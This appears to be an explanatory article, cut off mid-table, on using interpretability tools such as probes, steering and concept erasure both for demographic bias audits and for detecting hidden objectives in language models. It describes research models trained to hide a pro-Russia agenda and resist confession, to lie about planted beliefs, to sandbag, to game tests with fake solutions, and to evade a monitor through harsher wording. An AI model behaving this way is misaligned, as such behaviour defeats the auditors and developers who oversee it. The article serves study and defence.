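# Interpretability Tools for Bias Audits and for Detecting Hidden Model Objectives

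## What bias audits and hidden-objective audits look for

Interpretability research studies what a trained machine-learning model represents and how those representations lead to its outputs. People use its tools in two kinds of audit of language models. A bias audit tests whether a demographic attribute, such as race or gender, changes a model's decisions or its treatment of people when it should not. An alignment audit investigates whether a model has objectives or behaviours that its developers did not intend, or that it does not disclose when asked. Bias audits come mostly from AI ethics and alignment audits from AI safety, two fields that have separate literatures and a history of arguing over priorities. The fields still share many methods, and some researchers believe that work on one kind of audit also benefits the other. How far that is true depends partly on what each audit is trying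 to find out.

To test a language model that screens job applicants for bias, an auditor can give it a résumé and have it answer yes or no to an interview. The auditor then changes only the name, so that it suggests a Black candidate instead of a white one, or a woman instead of a man, and runs the model again. If the answers differ systematically over many résumés, the name is the cause. Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran tests of this kind in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. When the prompt contained realistic details about the employer, they found differences of up to 12% in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, the reasons sounded neutral.

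The alignment case comes from *AuditBench*, in which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4. They trained one version to subtly favor Russia's geopolitical interests when discussing policy, and then to resist attempts to make it confess. Someone who uses this model for recipes or spreadsheets will probably notice nothing, and someone who asks it outright about a hidden agenda will rarely get a true answer. An auditor has no reason to think of Russia in particular.

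Auditors cannot establish whether a model is biased or has a hidden objective by asking it, which is why they are interested in its internals in both cases.

### Activations, directions and access

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. Most of these numbers don't stand for one thing, so an auditor can't look up the "gender" number or the "Russia" number. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that his colleagues found a few single neurons with a clear meaning, but that the vast majority were "an incoherent pastiche of many different words and concepts".

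Researchers therefore look for combinations of numbers, which they call directions. The usual recipe is short. Collect activations on two sets of inputs that differ in the concept, average each set, and subtract:

d = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the two averages and d is the direction. In a toy example where activations have only two numbers, the average might be (5, 2) over texts about women and (1, 2) over texts about men. The difference is d = (4, 0), so the gender direction lies entirely along the first number. To see where a new activation falls along it, we scale d to length one, which gives u = (1, 0), and take the dot product of the activation and u. An activation of (4, 7) scores 4, which is closer to the women's average of 5 than to the men's average of 1. In a real model the direction involves many numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

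Most of the tools in both kinds of audit rely on the idea that a model represents concepts as directions in its activations. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property, such as gender, from activations. Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs, to shift its behaviour, and concept erasure removes or neutralises the part of an activation that lies along a concept's direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey, lists the idea that concepts lie along directions among the field's core hypotheses. It may hold better for gender than for something as diffuse as an objective.

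Outsiders often lack the access needed to read a model's activations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs to a system and study the outputs. White-box access lets the auditor inspect all of the system's internals, including the weights (the numbers that training sets), the activations and the gradients (which show how the output would shift if the weights changed), and train the model further. Grey-box access falls between the two and may include some activations. The paper also defines "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. Common usage is looser. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, call any tool white-box if it inspects or modifies internal representations.

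Researchers disagree about how much access an audit needs. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box queries can reveal failures but can hardly rule them out, since nobody can try every input. They apply this to fairness as well as deception. A system may pass simple statistical tests for non-discrimination and still have biases in its underlying reasoning, and a developer who knows the tests can patch the outputs on those cases. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) instead emphasizes the value of black-box access, treating it as the minimum for any audit and a good fit for AI because the results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice".

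"Guaranteed" seems too strong, since the results hold only for the inputs that the auditor thought to try. But the point is persuasive for a hiring model, because the harm is the decision, and a record of decisions is direct evidence of it. It is much less persuasive for a model that conceals something. Amodei notes that "external behavior is not reliable" when deceit is what an auditor wants to find, and he compares the method to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. That is an argument from principle, and the evidence so far does not support it very well. In *AuditBench*, the automated investigators did best with black-box tools.

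### What the auditor knows beforehand

A bias audit usually starts from a variable that somebody has already named. The law and a long record of discrimination supply the candidates, and in some places the audit itself is compulsory, as with New York City's requirement for automated hiring tools. Once the attribute is fixed, the auditor can build matched inputs and compute a number. Write f(x, a) for the model's decision on résumé x with a name that signals group a, with 1 for an interview and 0 for a rejection. Over n résumés the gap between groups a and b is

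gap = (1/n) Σ [ f(xᵢ, a) − f(xᵢ, b) ]

A bias audit is a counterfactual experiment in which the auditor changes one thing in the input and measures how the model's behaviour changes. The result depends on which inputs the auditor builds. Karvonen and Marks, for example, found small gaps with bare prompts and large ones with realistic prompts. But the quantity being measured is defined, so auditors who disagree are at least trying to measure the same thing.

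The auditor of PRISM-4 has no variable to put in the formula. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours across their models, including flattery, invented citations about AI safety, and inserting messages about AI welfare into text that the model treats as synthetic training data. The investigator, in this case an AI agent, is not given the list. It submits ten written guesses and succeeds if one of them describes the planted behaviour. Checking a guess against evidence was easier than coming up with the right one, because "generating the right hypothesis from a large space of possibilities is hard". One model responds to impossible programming problems with fake solutions that only satisfy the tests. An interpretability tool found internal features in this model related to the format of competitive programming problems. This was a good lead, but the agents missed it and asked generic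 questions about puzzles and code.

Bias audits and hidden-objective audits differ more in what the auditor knows than in how the model behaves. In one of the 14 behaviours, for example, the model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. This is structurally a bias, because the model treats people differently according to the group they belong to. An auditor who thought to vary the user's employer could expose it with matched prompts, as in the hiring test. But few auditors would think of this, and the agents rarely found the behaviour through ordinary conversation.

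Bias auditors face a milder form of the same problem. Even without a name on the résumé, a model can infer race from membership of an alumni group at Morehouse College, most of whose students are Black, so the auditor has to guess which details indicate race. Some attributes are also not on anyone's list of biases to test. Karvonen and Marks worry about "other, less scrutinized biases" because if fixes for race and gender bias break this easily, there is little reason to expect much from protections against the others.

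The choice of tools also depends on whether the auditor knows which variable to look for. Computing a direction for gender requires texts sorted by gender, which are easy to find. But a direction for loyalty to Russia requires examples of the model being loyal to Russia, and an auditor could collect those only by already knowing about the loyalty. One way around this is to use a more general direction. Sheshadri and colleagues computed one for honesty from pairs of honest and dishonest replies, hoping that steering a model along it would make the model reveal what it was hiding. This mostly made the results worse, because the models confessed to faults they did not have. The other way is to use tools that need no labels from the auditor. Sparse autoencoders are networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Activation-to-text tools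 are models that describe another model's activations in ordinary language. Either can suggest a hypothesis to an auditor who has none, which explains much of the interest in them among alignment researchers.

### Three claims of shared benefit

The claim that interpretability work for fairness also serves alignment, or the reverse, can mean at least three things: that the same technique works for both jobs, that a tool validated on bias deserves some trust on hidden objectives, or that money and staff spent on one job also serve the other. One of these can be true without the others. A technique that works for both jobs might still need separate validation for each, or everyone who can operate it might be busy with only one.

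The claim about technique has the most support. Karvonen and Marks trace their method back to concept erasure, which began as a way of removing protected attributes, such as gender, from a model's representations. Other researchers later used a close relative of it to stop models from refusing requests, and made models more honest by adding directions to their representations. Karvonen and Marks then brought the newer versions back to race and gender. Casper and colleagues make a single case for white-box tools that covers fairness, deception and sycophancy (the tendency of a model to pander to its user), and their worked example could belong to either kind of audit. An auditor wants to know whether a chat model will answer conservatives and liberals differently. If no classifier can tell from the model's internals which of the two the user is, that is stronger evidence that the model won't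 than any number of sample conversations. This condition is hard to meet, since a model that has just read "I am a conservative" will probably represent that fact somewhere. The test also works only because the auditor has already named politics as the variable.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, likewise put both kinds of audit into one framework. They count biases among the failures that do not go away as models grow, and they say that alignment "cannot be fully established without interpretability". They also acknowledge that comparisons with simpler methods are often missing, and that in one benchmark prompting and further training often beat interpretability methods at steering a model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also calls for comparing these tools with the alternatives in every safety use. Amodei makes a broader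 claim, that many of the risks of generative AI are "ultimately consequences of this opacity", and he wants something like an MRI scan that would find a wide range of faults. He does not name demographic bias among them. His closest example is mortgage lending, where the law requires explanations for decisions, and he mentions it as an obstacle to selling AI.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a survey of the AI ethics and safety literatures, gives some reason to doubt how much the two share in practice. Algorithmic bias and fairness appear chiefly in the ethics papers, while most methods of mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal mechanisms), including sparse autoencoders, appear only in the safety papers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) treats "transparency" in ethics and "interpretability" in safety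 as answers to the same problem of opacity. If that is right, part of the divide is vocabulary. But the two fields can work on the same problem without using the same tools, and the hiring study looks like an exception.

Few researchers claim outright that validating a method in one setting validates it in others, though it is easy to assume. Orgad and colleagues come closest, arguing that success in a real application is evidence that a method's findings reflect "genuine model behavior rather than artifacts of a particular analysis". If so, success in hiring should be some evidence that the method works elsewhere. But they also want researchers to demonstrate transfer between settings, which suggests that they do not assume it. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, they argue that the field has no agreed standard for checking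 its claims even within one task. They describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly right and that their methods were not comparable. They also argue that each family of tools can mislead in a different way: probes pick up correlations that play no part in what the model does, a sparse feature can miss some instances of the concept on its label, and steering may weaken on inputs unlike those on which it was developed.

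*AuditBench* found that tools that helped on models with one kind of training often failed, or did harm, on models with another kind, even though the planted behaviours were the same. Success in one of the two kinds of audit is therefore not enough evidence that a tool will work in the other. After erasing a gender direction, an auditor can rerun the matched résumés to see whether the gap has closed, but there is no comparable test after a search for hidden objectives in a real model. In a survey of whether understanding models makes them safer, Barez and colleagues say it is still unclear whether current methods can deal with the failures that behavioural tests miss.

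The disagreement over money and staff is older and more political. Many critics of AI safety hold that it takes resources away from people whom AI systems are harming now. *Mind the Gap!* calls this the distraction argument and lists the resources as "talent, funding, and attention". *Whose Safety?* (2026) supports a related complaint with a count of 2,182 safety papers, of which none names Black communities and 37% frame no harm at all. But only 28 of the papers (1.3%) are about catastrophic risk, which fits badly with the claim that the field neglects present harms because it is preoccupied with catastrophe. Most of the papers seem to be about what models do, without identifying any particular victim. Because the count is based on how papers describe harm, it cannot show whether their techniques would help a fairness auditor. It is better evidence that these researchers are not aiming at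 fairness.

Others reject the opposition between the camps. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviews the safety literature, finds much work on immediate and practical problems, including interpretability, and argues for a broad conception of the field. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) warns that if safety means only preventing future catastrophe, research on present harms is "automatically deprioritized" and can count as safety work only by showing that it reduces catastrophic risk. Under that definition, a fairness project needs the shared-benefit claim to get funding, so its researchers have a motive to make the claim whether or not it is true. Some people in AI safety would also resist sharing. Orgad and colleagues cite several who regard safety as the only proper goal of practical interpretability, and some who see improvements in model performance as a dangerous side effect.

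These sources contain no figures on budgets or working hours, which would be the direct evidence on resources. They do contain a little evidence on staff. Samuel Marks, the second author of the hiring study, works at Anthropic and is also an author of *AuditBench*. Adam Karvonen, the hiring study's first author, later led the work on activation oracles, an activation-to-text tool that *AuditBench* tests. So at least two people have used their skills in work on both bias audits and hidden-objective audits. It is harder to say whether a grant for one would have paid for the other.

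## Probes that test what a model represents

To train a probe, an auditor starts with labelled texts, some with the property of interest and some without. The auditor runs the model on each text and saves the activation at one layer and one token, often the last, because by then the model has processed the whole text. The auditor then trains the probe on only these activations and the labels.

There are two common ways to turn these into a direction. One is the subtraction of averages described earlier, known as the difference in means. The other is logistic regression, which fits a weight to each number in the activation and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

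p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for texts with the property and close to 0 for the rest. The weights also define a direction. It usually differs slightly from the difference in means, because logistic regression depends most on the texts that are hard to tell apart, while the difference in means treats all texts alike.

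Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and an auditor has three honest replies at (1, 3), (2, 1) and (0, 2) and three deceptive ones at (4, 5), (5, 7) and (3, 6). The averages are (1, 2) and (4, 6), so the difference is (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives u = (0.6, 0.8). Each reply's score is the dot product of its activation with u. The honest replies score 3.0, 2.0 and 1.6, and the deceptive ones score 6.4, 8.6 and 6.6. A threshold of 4.7, halfway between the two groups' average scores, separates all six. A new reply at (6, 2) scores 5.2, so the probe flags it as deceptive.

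If the auditor can tolerate only one false alarm per hundred ordinary replies, the threshold must rise to 6.5, which one in 100 ordinary replies exceeds. The probe then no longer flags the new reply or the deceptive reply that scored 6.4. Researchers often summarise a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The probe's AUROC on the six original replies is 1, but at the stricter threshold it misses one deceptive reply in three.

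### Encoded and used

A high AUROC shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. Later layers compute weighted sums of the activations, and information along a direction they give no weight has no effect on the output. Suppose a hiring model stores the candidate's gender in the first number of its activations and experience in the second, and computes its decision from the second alone. A gender probe would work perfectly on this model, even though changing the gender would never change a decision. Models can be expected to carry unused information like this, because a model that has read the name Emily has to keep track of the name to write a reply, and the name carries information about gender.

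Researchers use control tasks to check that a probe isn't just memorising labels. They train the same kind of probe on the same activations but replace the real labels with arbitrary ones, for example by assigning each name a random label. If the new probe predicts these labels nearly as well, this kind of probe is flexible enough to memorise, and its success on the real labels is weak evidence about what the model represents. This is one reason to prefer simple linear probes. But a probe can pass this check even when the model doesn't use the property to produce its output.

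To test whether the model uses the direction a probe has found, the auditor has to steer along that direction or erase it while the model runs, and see whether the behaviour changes. If nothing changes, the model probably does not use that direction at that layer, though it may hold the same information elsewhere. If the behaviour changes, the direction can affect the output, but it is less certain that it does so in normal operation, because strong steering may push the activation well outside its usual range.

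### A probe for perceived expertise

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, apply both steps to fairness. They ask whether a model that treats demographic groups alike may still represent some of them as less competent. Their labelled texts are short sentences that they wrote by hand. The expert set R⁺ has sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and the novice set R⁻ has sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". They average the activations over the tokens of each sentence, then over each set, and subtract:

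e = (1/|R⁺|) Σ h⁺ − (1/|R⁻|) Σ h⁻

The expertise score of a user's message C is the projection of its last token's activation onto this vector:

E(C) = h_last · e / ‖e‖

They need no threshold, because they compare average scores between groups instead of classifying anyone.

They tested three open models, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. GPT-5 wrote 100 questions for each of 20 common professions, ranging from apprentice to veteran level. After each question they added a phrase such as "For reference, I'm a woman", with or without the user's profession, and sampled five answers, for a total of 10,000 per group. They measured behaviour by the reading level of the answers, on the theory that people speak more simply to listeners they take for beginners. Reading level is the average of two standard formulas, which both use sentence length but combine it with either word length or the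 share of words that a fourth-grader would not know.

The score passes some basic checks. It rises in nearly every profession when the user claims the relevant job, and it is higher for adults than for children. It is also higher for college graduates, except in Gemma-2-2B. Steering in one direction along the vector made the answers of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B harder to read, and steering in the other direction made them easier to read.

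The vector may capture something broader than "expertise", though. Fuentes and Mueller built similar vectors for other workplace qualities, including leadership and creativity, and found that most of them point in much the same direction, so a higher score might reflect little more than a generally good impression.

Fuentes and Mueller mainly claim that the internal scores reveal biases that the answers do not show. They write that reading levels barely vary with race or gender, while expertise scores do. Gemma-2-2B, for example, scored White and Black users above Hispanic and Asian ones. But the caption of the figure that plots these results describes both measures and reports no significant differences between gender and race groups, without limiting this to reading levels. They may have meant only reading levels, which would fit their text, but as printed the caption contradicts their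 claim.

The paper's other results don't settle the matter. Expertise scores did differ by gender within some professions, but the direction varied with the profession and the model. When race and gender were combined, Gemma-2-9B scored White men considerably lower than other groups and Black and Hispanic women higher, which did not match the usual stereotype. The reading levels of the answers also showed a small but consistent tilt towards Asian users. Income had the clearest effect, with "high income" users getting more complex answers in most professions. Yet Gemma-2-9B gave "low income" users high expertise scores, which fits poorly with the idea that the score drives the reading level.

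In Fuentes and Mueller's hiring experiment, the models answered yes or no to 111 résumés for an IT job, each shown under names suggesting a Black or White man or woman. They steered the models with the general expertise vector and with another vector they built for hiring from pairs of résumés, one that suited a job and one that did not. The table gives the percentage of candidates hired.

| Model | Vector | Pushed down | No steering | Pushed up |
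|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | general | 24.8 | 49.6 | 74.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | general | 52.7 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | general | 41.2 | 95.3 | 98.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | hiring | 39.4 | 48.9 | 50.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | hiring | 71.4 | 78.2 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | hiring | 2.7 | 95.3 | 100.0 |

Steering along these directions can change decisions, in most cases by a lot. Fuentes and Mueller used strong steering, though. They settled on five times the vector, and in one case ten times, when the vector is already the whole difference between an expert and a novice. In Llama-3-8B, steering the expertise score down cut hiring by more than half, but without steering, the rejected candidates had slightly higher expertise scores than the hired ones. So the direction can affect hiring, but it doesn't explain whom the model normally hires.

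Fuentes and Mueller conclude in the main text that the internal signals behind hiring differ between demographic groups even though hiring rates do not. But their appendix reports no significant differences by race or gender in either the signals or the hiring rates. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, the four groups' average expertise scores range from 34.91 to 35.07. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence of a hidden race or gender bias in hiring. It doesn't rule one out, because the prompts were bare and Karvonen and Marks found large gaps only with realistic prompts. Fuentes and Mueller do show that a fairness auditor can build a vector from a few sentences and confirm by steering that it affects decisions. For race and gender, their claim about latent bias holds only for some models and occupations in the question task.

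### Probes for deception

Alignment researchers build probes in the same way, with honest and deceptive replies as the two groups. Much recent work starts from a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues described in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). They took simple factual statements and put each one after an instruction to be honest and again after an instruction to be dishonest. They used the activations within each statement, except those on its last few tokens, to train a logistic regression to distinguish the two cases. The statement is the same in both cases, so the probe has to rely on what the instruction changed. A new reply's score is the average of the probe's scores across its tokens, and the threshold is meant to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies by mistake.

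They tested the probe on situations unlike the training data. In one, the model acts as a trading bot that receives an inside tip, and if it trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information. Other tests involve role-play with a motive to lie, and sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false-alarm rate. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rebuilt the probe and could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across replies, instead of from one score per reply. Correcting this lowered detection on the role-play test from 96% to 73.2%.

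The choice of threshold also matters a great deal in newer work. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the positive cases at a 2% false-alarm rate and only 18.9% at 1%. Low false-alarm rates matter in monitoring because honest replies vastly outnumber deceptive ones. The activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model that the researchers ran over transcripts of Gemini at work. The probe therefore detected how one model represents another's transcript, which may be useful for monitoring but can't show what Gemini itself intended.

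Probes also do much worse on data unlike their training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five probes on unfamiliar deception data and got AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.72. At a 1% false-alarm rate, each probe caught less than 8% of the deceptive cases. A change of writing style can be enough to break a probe. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes with an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean text, but their performance collapsed when the style changed. Adding varied styles to the training data brought the average AUROC back to about 0.98, even on styles not included in that data. This is encouraging, but an auditor has to know that style is the problem to apply the fix.

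von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, examined what such probes are actually tracking. They had three models answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and as characters who reject the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most of the eight earlier probes they tested told true answers from false ones fairly well. But each true answer followed the assistant prompt and each false one followed a character prompt, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the prompt. They then placed both answers after the same character prompt. On Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC of Goldowsky-Dill's instruction-based probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438, worse than guessing.

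Part of the reason seems to be that the probe responds to obedience. In another test, the model is told to put the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the auditor supplies either "[11]", which is false but follows the format, or "(13)", which is true but breaks it. The same probe scored 0.170 here, so it mostly ranked the false answers as more honest than the true ones. Every earlier probe did worse than chance on this test, except one whose rankings were already reversed elsewhere. Honest training examples are usually also obedient, so they don't determine which of the two qualities a probe learns to detect.

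von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe that included questions where the instructions demand a wrong answer, so that obedience and truth came apart. It scored 0.976 with the shared character prompt and a perfect 1.000 on the obedience test. They point out that the perfect score is no surprise, because they designed the training data to remove that confusion. They also expect that there are other confusions they haven't found. On Gemma 4, a probe by Cooney and colleagues passed all three of their tests for confusions and still scored 0.171 with the shared prompt.

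Auditors looking for hidden objectives care most about models that learned to lie in training. Cooney and colleagues trained models to hold a hidden belief or disposition, reason about it privately and deny it in their replies. The Goldowsky-Dill probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on lies that a prompt asked for, but only 0.52 on the trained models. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing gives 0.5. Cooney and colleagues' own probe, which reads the activation where the model answers the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. AUROCs held up better, at 0.75 for both probes, so the probes' scores still partly separated lies from honest replies even where the threshold no longer worked.

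*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports a more favourable result, concluding that probes detect sabotage effectively and catch deception that the model never puts into words. Its training set is far broader than the earlier ones, with 152,980 examples, half honest and half deceptive, from 28 families of tasks. This breadth may fix some of the failures above, as varied styles fixed Kumar's. Its tests also have a cleaner target, because labelling them does not require deciding what the model believed. They compare honest episodes with ones in which the model carries out an attack, and count the steps after the attack begins as positives.

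### Where the labels come from

All of these scores depend on someone having labelled the test replies correctly. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have such labels for strategic deception, the kind that matters most. (Chughtai also co-wrote the Goldowsky-Dill paper, so this is partly self-criticism.) They define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome, so a correct label requires knowing what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

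Strategic deception is hard to tell from reflex. An opossum playing dead misleads predators without any plan, while a poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably closer to the opossum, and a probe that works on it may not detect strategic deception. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to vary what the target of the deception seems to know and check whether the model's behaviour adapts.

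Role-play makes it harder to tell whether a model is lying. In one honesty benchmark, the model is given the role of a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. When Smith and colleagues gave this prompt to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it wrote a scene in which the agent snaps to attention. The benchmark would count the reply as dishonest, but an author writing a lying character isn't lying to anyone. When asked who would send prompts like these, the model often guessed an AI safety researcher.

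A prompt can also change what the model believes, in which case there is no lie to detect. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They take this as a sign that the prompt had changed Gemini's belief about its identity. With the secret agent and similar prompts, by contrast, telling Gemini to stop role-playing nearly always worked.

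Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems and find each useful but insufficient. Detecting statements the model believes are false, rather than deception, removes the question of intent, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes. Labels taken from the model's written reasoning are clear when the reasoning states a plan to deceive. However, this method labels every unspoken deception as honest, so a probe that only detects talk of deceiving would look perfect. Researchers could also train a model to hold a known belief and lie about it, but they would then have to check that the training worked. Smith and colleagues accept that probes trained on simple cases may generalise to strategic deception, but they argue that nobody can currently show this.

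Cooney and colleagues tried to answer this objection by verifying what their models believed. They trained one model to believe that the user is female and to deny knowing the user's gender. They looked for the belief in its private reasoning and tested it indirectly, such as by asking for a French translation in which the verb depends on the speaker's gender. The better of their two base models acted on the planted gender in 78% of such cases. They admit that this approach is circular, because proving that a model secretly believes something is itself a kind of lie detection, so their test set can include only lies that some method already catches.

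Another response is to choose a target that is easier to label. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as anything that contradicts what the default assistant consistently says when it has no reason to lie, which they can check by sampling five answers. Under this definition, the flat-earther's answers are lies even if the model doesn't mean to deceive, because they can mislead a user just as much. This seems reasonable for monitoring, but the resulting probe detects departures from the assistant's usual answers, so it would miss an objective that the assistant always hides.

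Demographic labels have none of these problems, because the auditor writes the race and gender into each input, so the label is correct regardless of how the model interprets the text. Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, took 98 sentences from hospital records and inserted each of eight combinations of race and gender, producing 784 labelled inputs. Soetan measures the probabilities of the model's output words, not its activations, but the same inputs would work for a probe. Names are slightly less exact as labels because they can also suggest class or age.

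This advantage covers only the attribute itself. It is easy to label whether a text mentions a woman, but labelling whether the model marks her down because she is a woman requires a counterfactual experiment, and labelling whether the model is hiding this raises all the difficulties of labelling deception. Smith and colleagues discuss a loan model that involves all three. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to summarise disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. An auditor can demonstrate the bias by changing the nationality on an application and comparing the summaries. Smith and colleagues suspect that the model has only picked up a habit of harsher wording, but they cannot say without further investigation whether it is being strategically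 deceptive.

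## Erasing and steering directions inside a model

Steering and erasure can show whether a model uses what a probe has found. They can also serve as a fix, because a developer can keep an edit that removes an unwanted behaviour. The arithmetic is nearly the same for both purposes, but fairness researchers mostly want the fix, while alignment researchers more often want to know how a model would behave without a certain representation, such as a representation of being tested.

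### Three ways to edit an activation

Let v be an activation, d the difference between two groups' average activations, and u the same direction scaled to length one. Additive steering adds a multiple of d:

v′ = v + αd

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. Ablation removes everything in the activation that lies along the direction:

v′ = v − (v·u)u

Affine concept editing, which Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, proposed, removes the same part but puts a fixed amount b in its place:

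v′ = v − (v·u)u + bu

For race and gender, Karvonen and Marks set b halfway between the two groups' average scores:

b = ½(μ₊·u + μ₋·u)

Suppose u = (1, 0) and the two groups' averages score +3 and −1, so the neutral point is 1. A résumé with the activation (2.6, 5) becomes (1, 5) under affine editing and (0, 5) under ablation. Neither edit changes the second number, which might represent experience. Now suppose the same résumé has the activation (−0.4, 5) when it carries a name from the other group. Either edit makes the two versions' activations identical, so the model can't use this activation to treat them differently. Additive steering shifts both versions by the same amount, which may change how the model treats everyone but keeps the difference between the groups. With d = (4, 0) and α = −0.5, the two versions become (0.6, 5) and (−2.4, 5), which are still 3 apart.

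Ablation treats zero as "no race" or "no gender". Marshall and colleagues point out that this is unjustified, because typical activations are often far from zero. In the example, zero is closer to the second group's average than to the first's, so ablation makes every candidate look somewhat like a member of the second group. If the averages were +30 and +26, ablation would move every candidate's activation far outside the model's normal range. Karvonen and Marks may have seen a similar problem in their early trials, where ablation left Gemma-3 unable to give valid answers. They suggest that the model's unusually large activations might be the reason.

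The full method also divides each number in the difference by its standard deviation before scaling the difference to length one, so that numbers that vary widely in all texts count for less. It then applies the edits for race and gender together, at every token and every layer.

### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

Earlier studies had found that a sentence telling a model not to discriminate removed race and gender bias from its decisions. Karvonen and Marks tested whether this still worked in more realistic conditions. They took 111 real résumés for IT jobs and added names and pronouns that suggested a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, which ranged from a brief legal reminder to several paragraphs on fairness. One of the four explicitly ruled out favouring historically disadvantaged groups.

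In the simple version of the test, the four open models had racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. Some prompts also said that the company had more than 200 applicants and could interview only 10. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black candidates. Three closed models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gaps were 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and 15 with particular instructions. Gender gaps were generally smaller and favoured women.

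The direction of the bias was the same in every model and for all three companies in the study. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's description caused it, but removing that language made little difference. The cause is still unclear. The instructions could be part of it. Every prompt contained one, so we can't tell from the main results what the models would have done without them.

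Asking the closed models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also called for selectivity. Karvonen and Marks checked the models' justifications with a keyword search and a review by GPT-4o, and found no mention of race or gender. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which has training in extended reasoning, in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. Its decision changed with the demographic signal on 63 résumés, and none of its reasoning mentioned this.

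In one of their examples, the résumé describes about twenty years of IT work in the military. When the name was Tamika Williams, the model noted the unpolished format and dated technology but judged the candidate "interview-worthy". When the name was Todd Baker, it rejected the candidate and cited the same two weaknesses. An auditor reading either answer alone would have no reason to object. This apparent concealment requires no intent, because a model can easily produce a justification for a hiring decision whatever the real cause was. Karvonen and Marks think written reasoning may be more reliable on problems that a model can't solve without it.

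They could edit only the open models, because the edit requires access to activations. They computed the directions from a separate set of synthetic scenarios, so none of the test résumés contributed to them. After editing, the gaps were typically under 1 point and always below 2.5 points, both for Meta's details and for a selective job at General Motors.

Karvonen and Marks also tested résumés that had no names but listed membership of a college's alumni network. Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, stood in for Black candidates, and Georgetown and Emory for White ones. Howard was paired with Georgetown and Morehouse with Emory, since each pair shares a city and has broadly similar standing. The models favoured the candidates from Howard and Morehouse, and editing again brought the gaps below 2.5 points. This matters for fairness work because editing reduced a bias that removing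 names, the usual way to anonymise a résumé, would have missed. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can also suggest prestige or region. Their best evidence that the models were responding to race is that editing out a race direction learned from other texts removed most of the effect.

The edit had some drawbacks. The table shows each model's score on MMLU (a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge) and the share of candidates it accepted in the realistic setting, before and after editing. All figures are percentages.

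| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92 | 79.82 | 39.7 | 32.9 |
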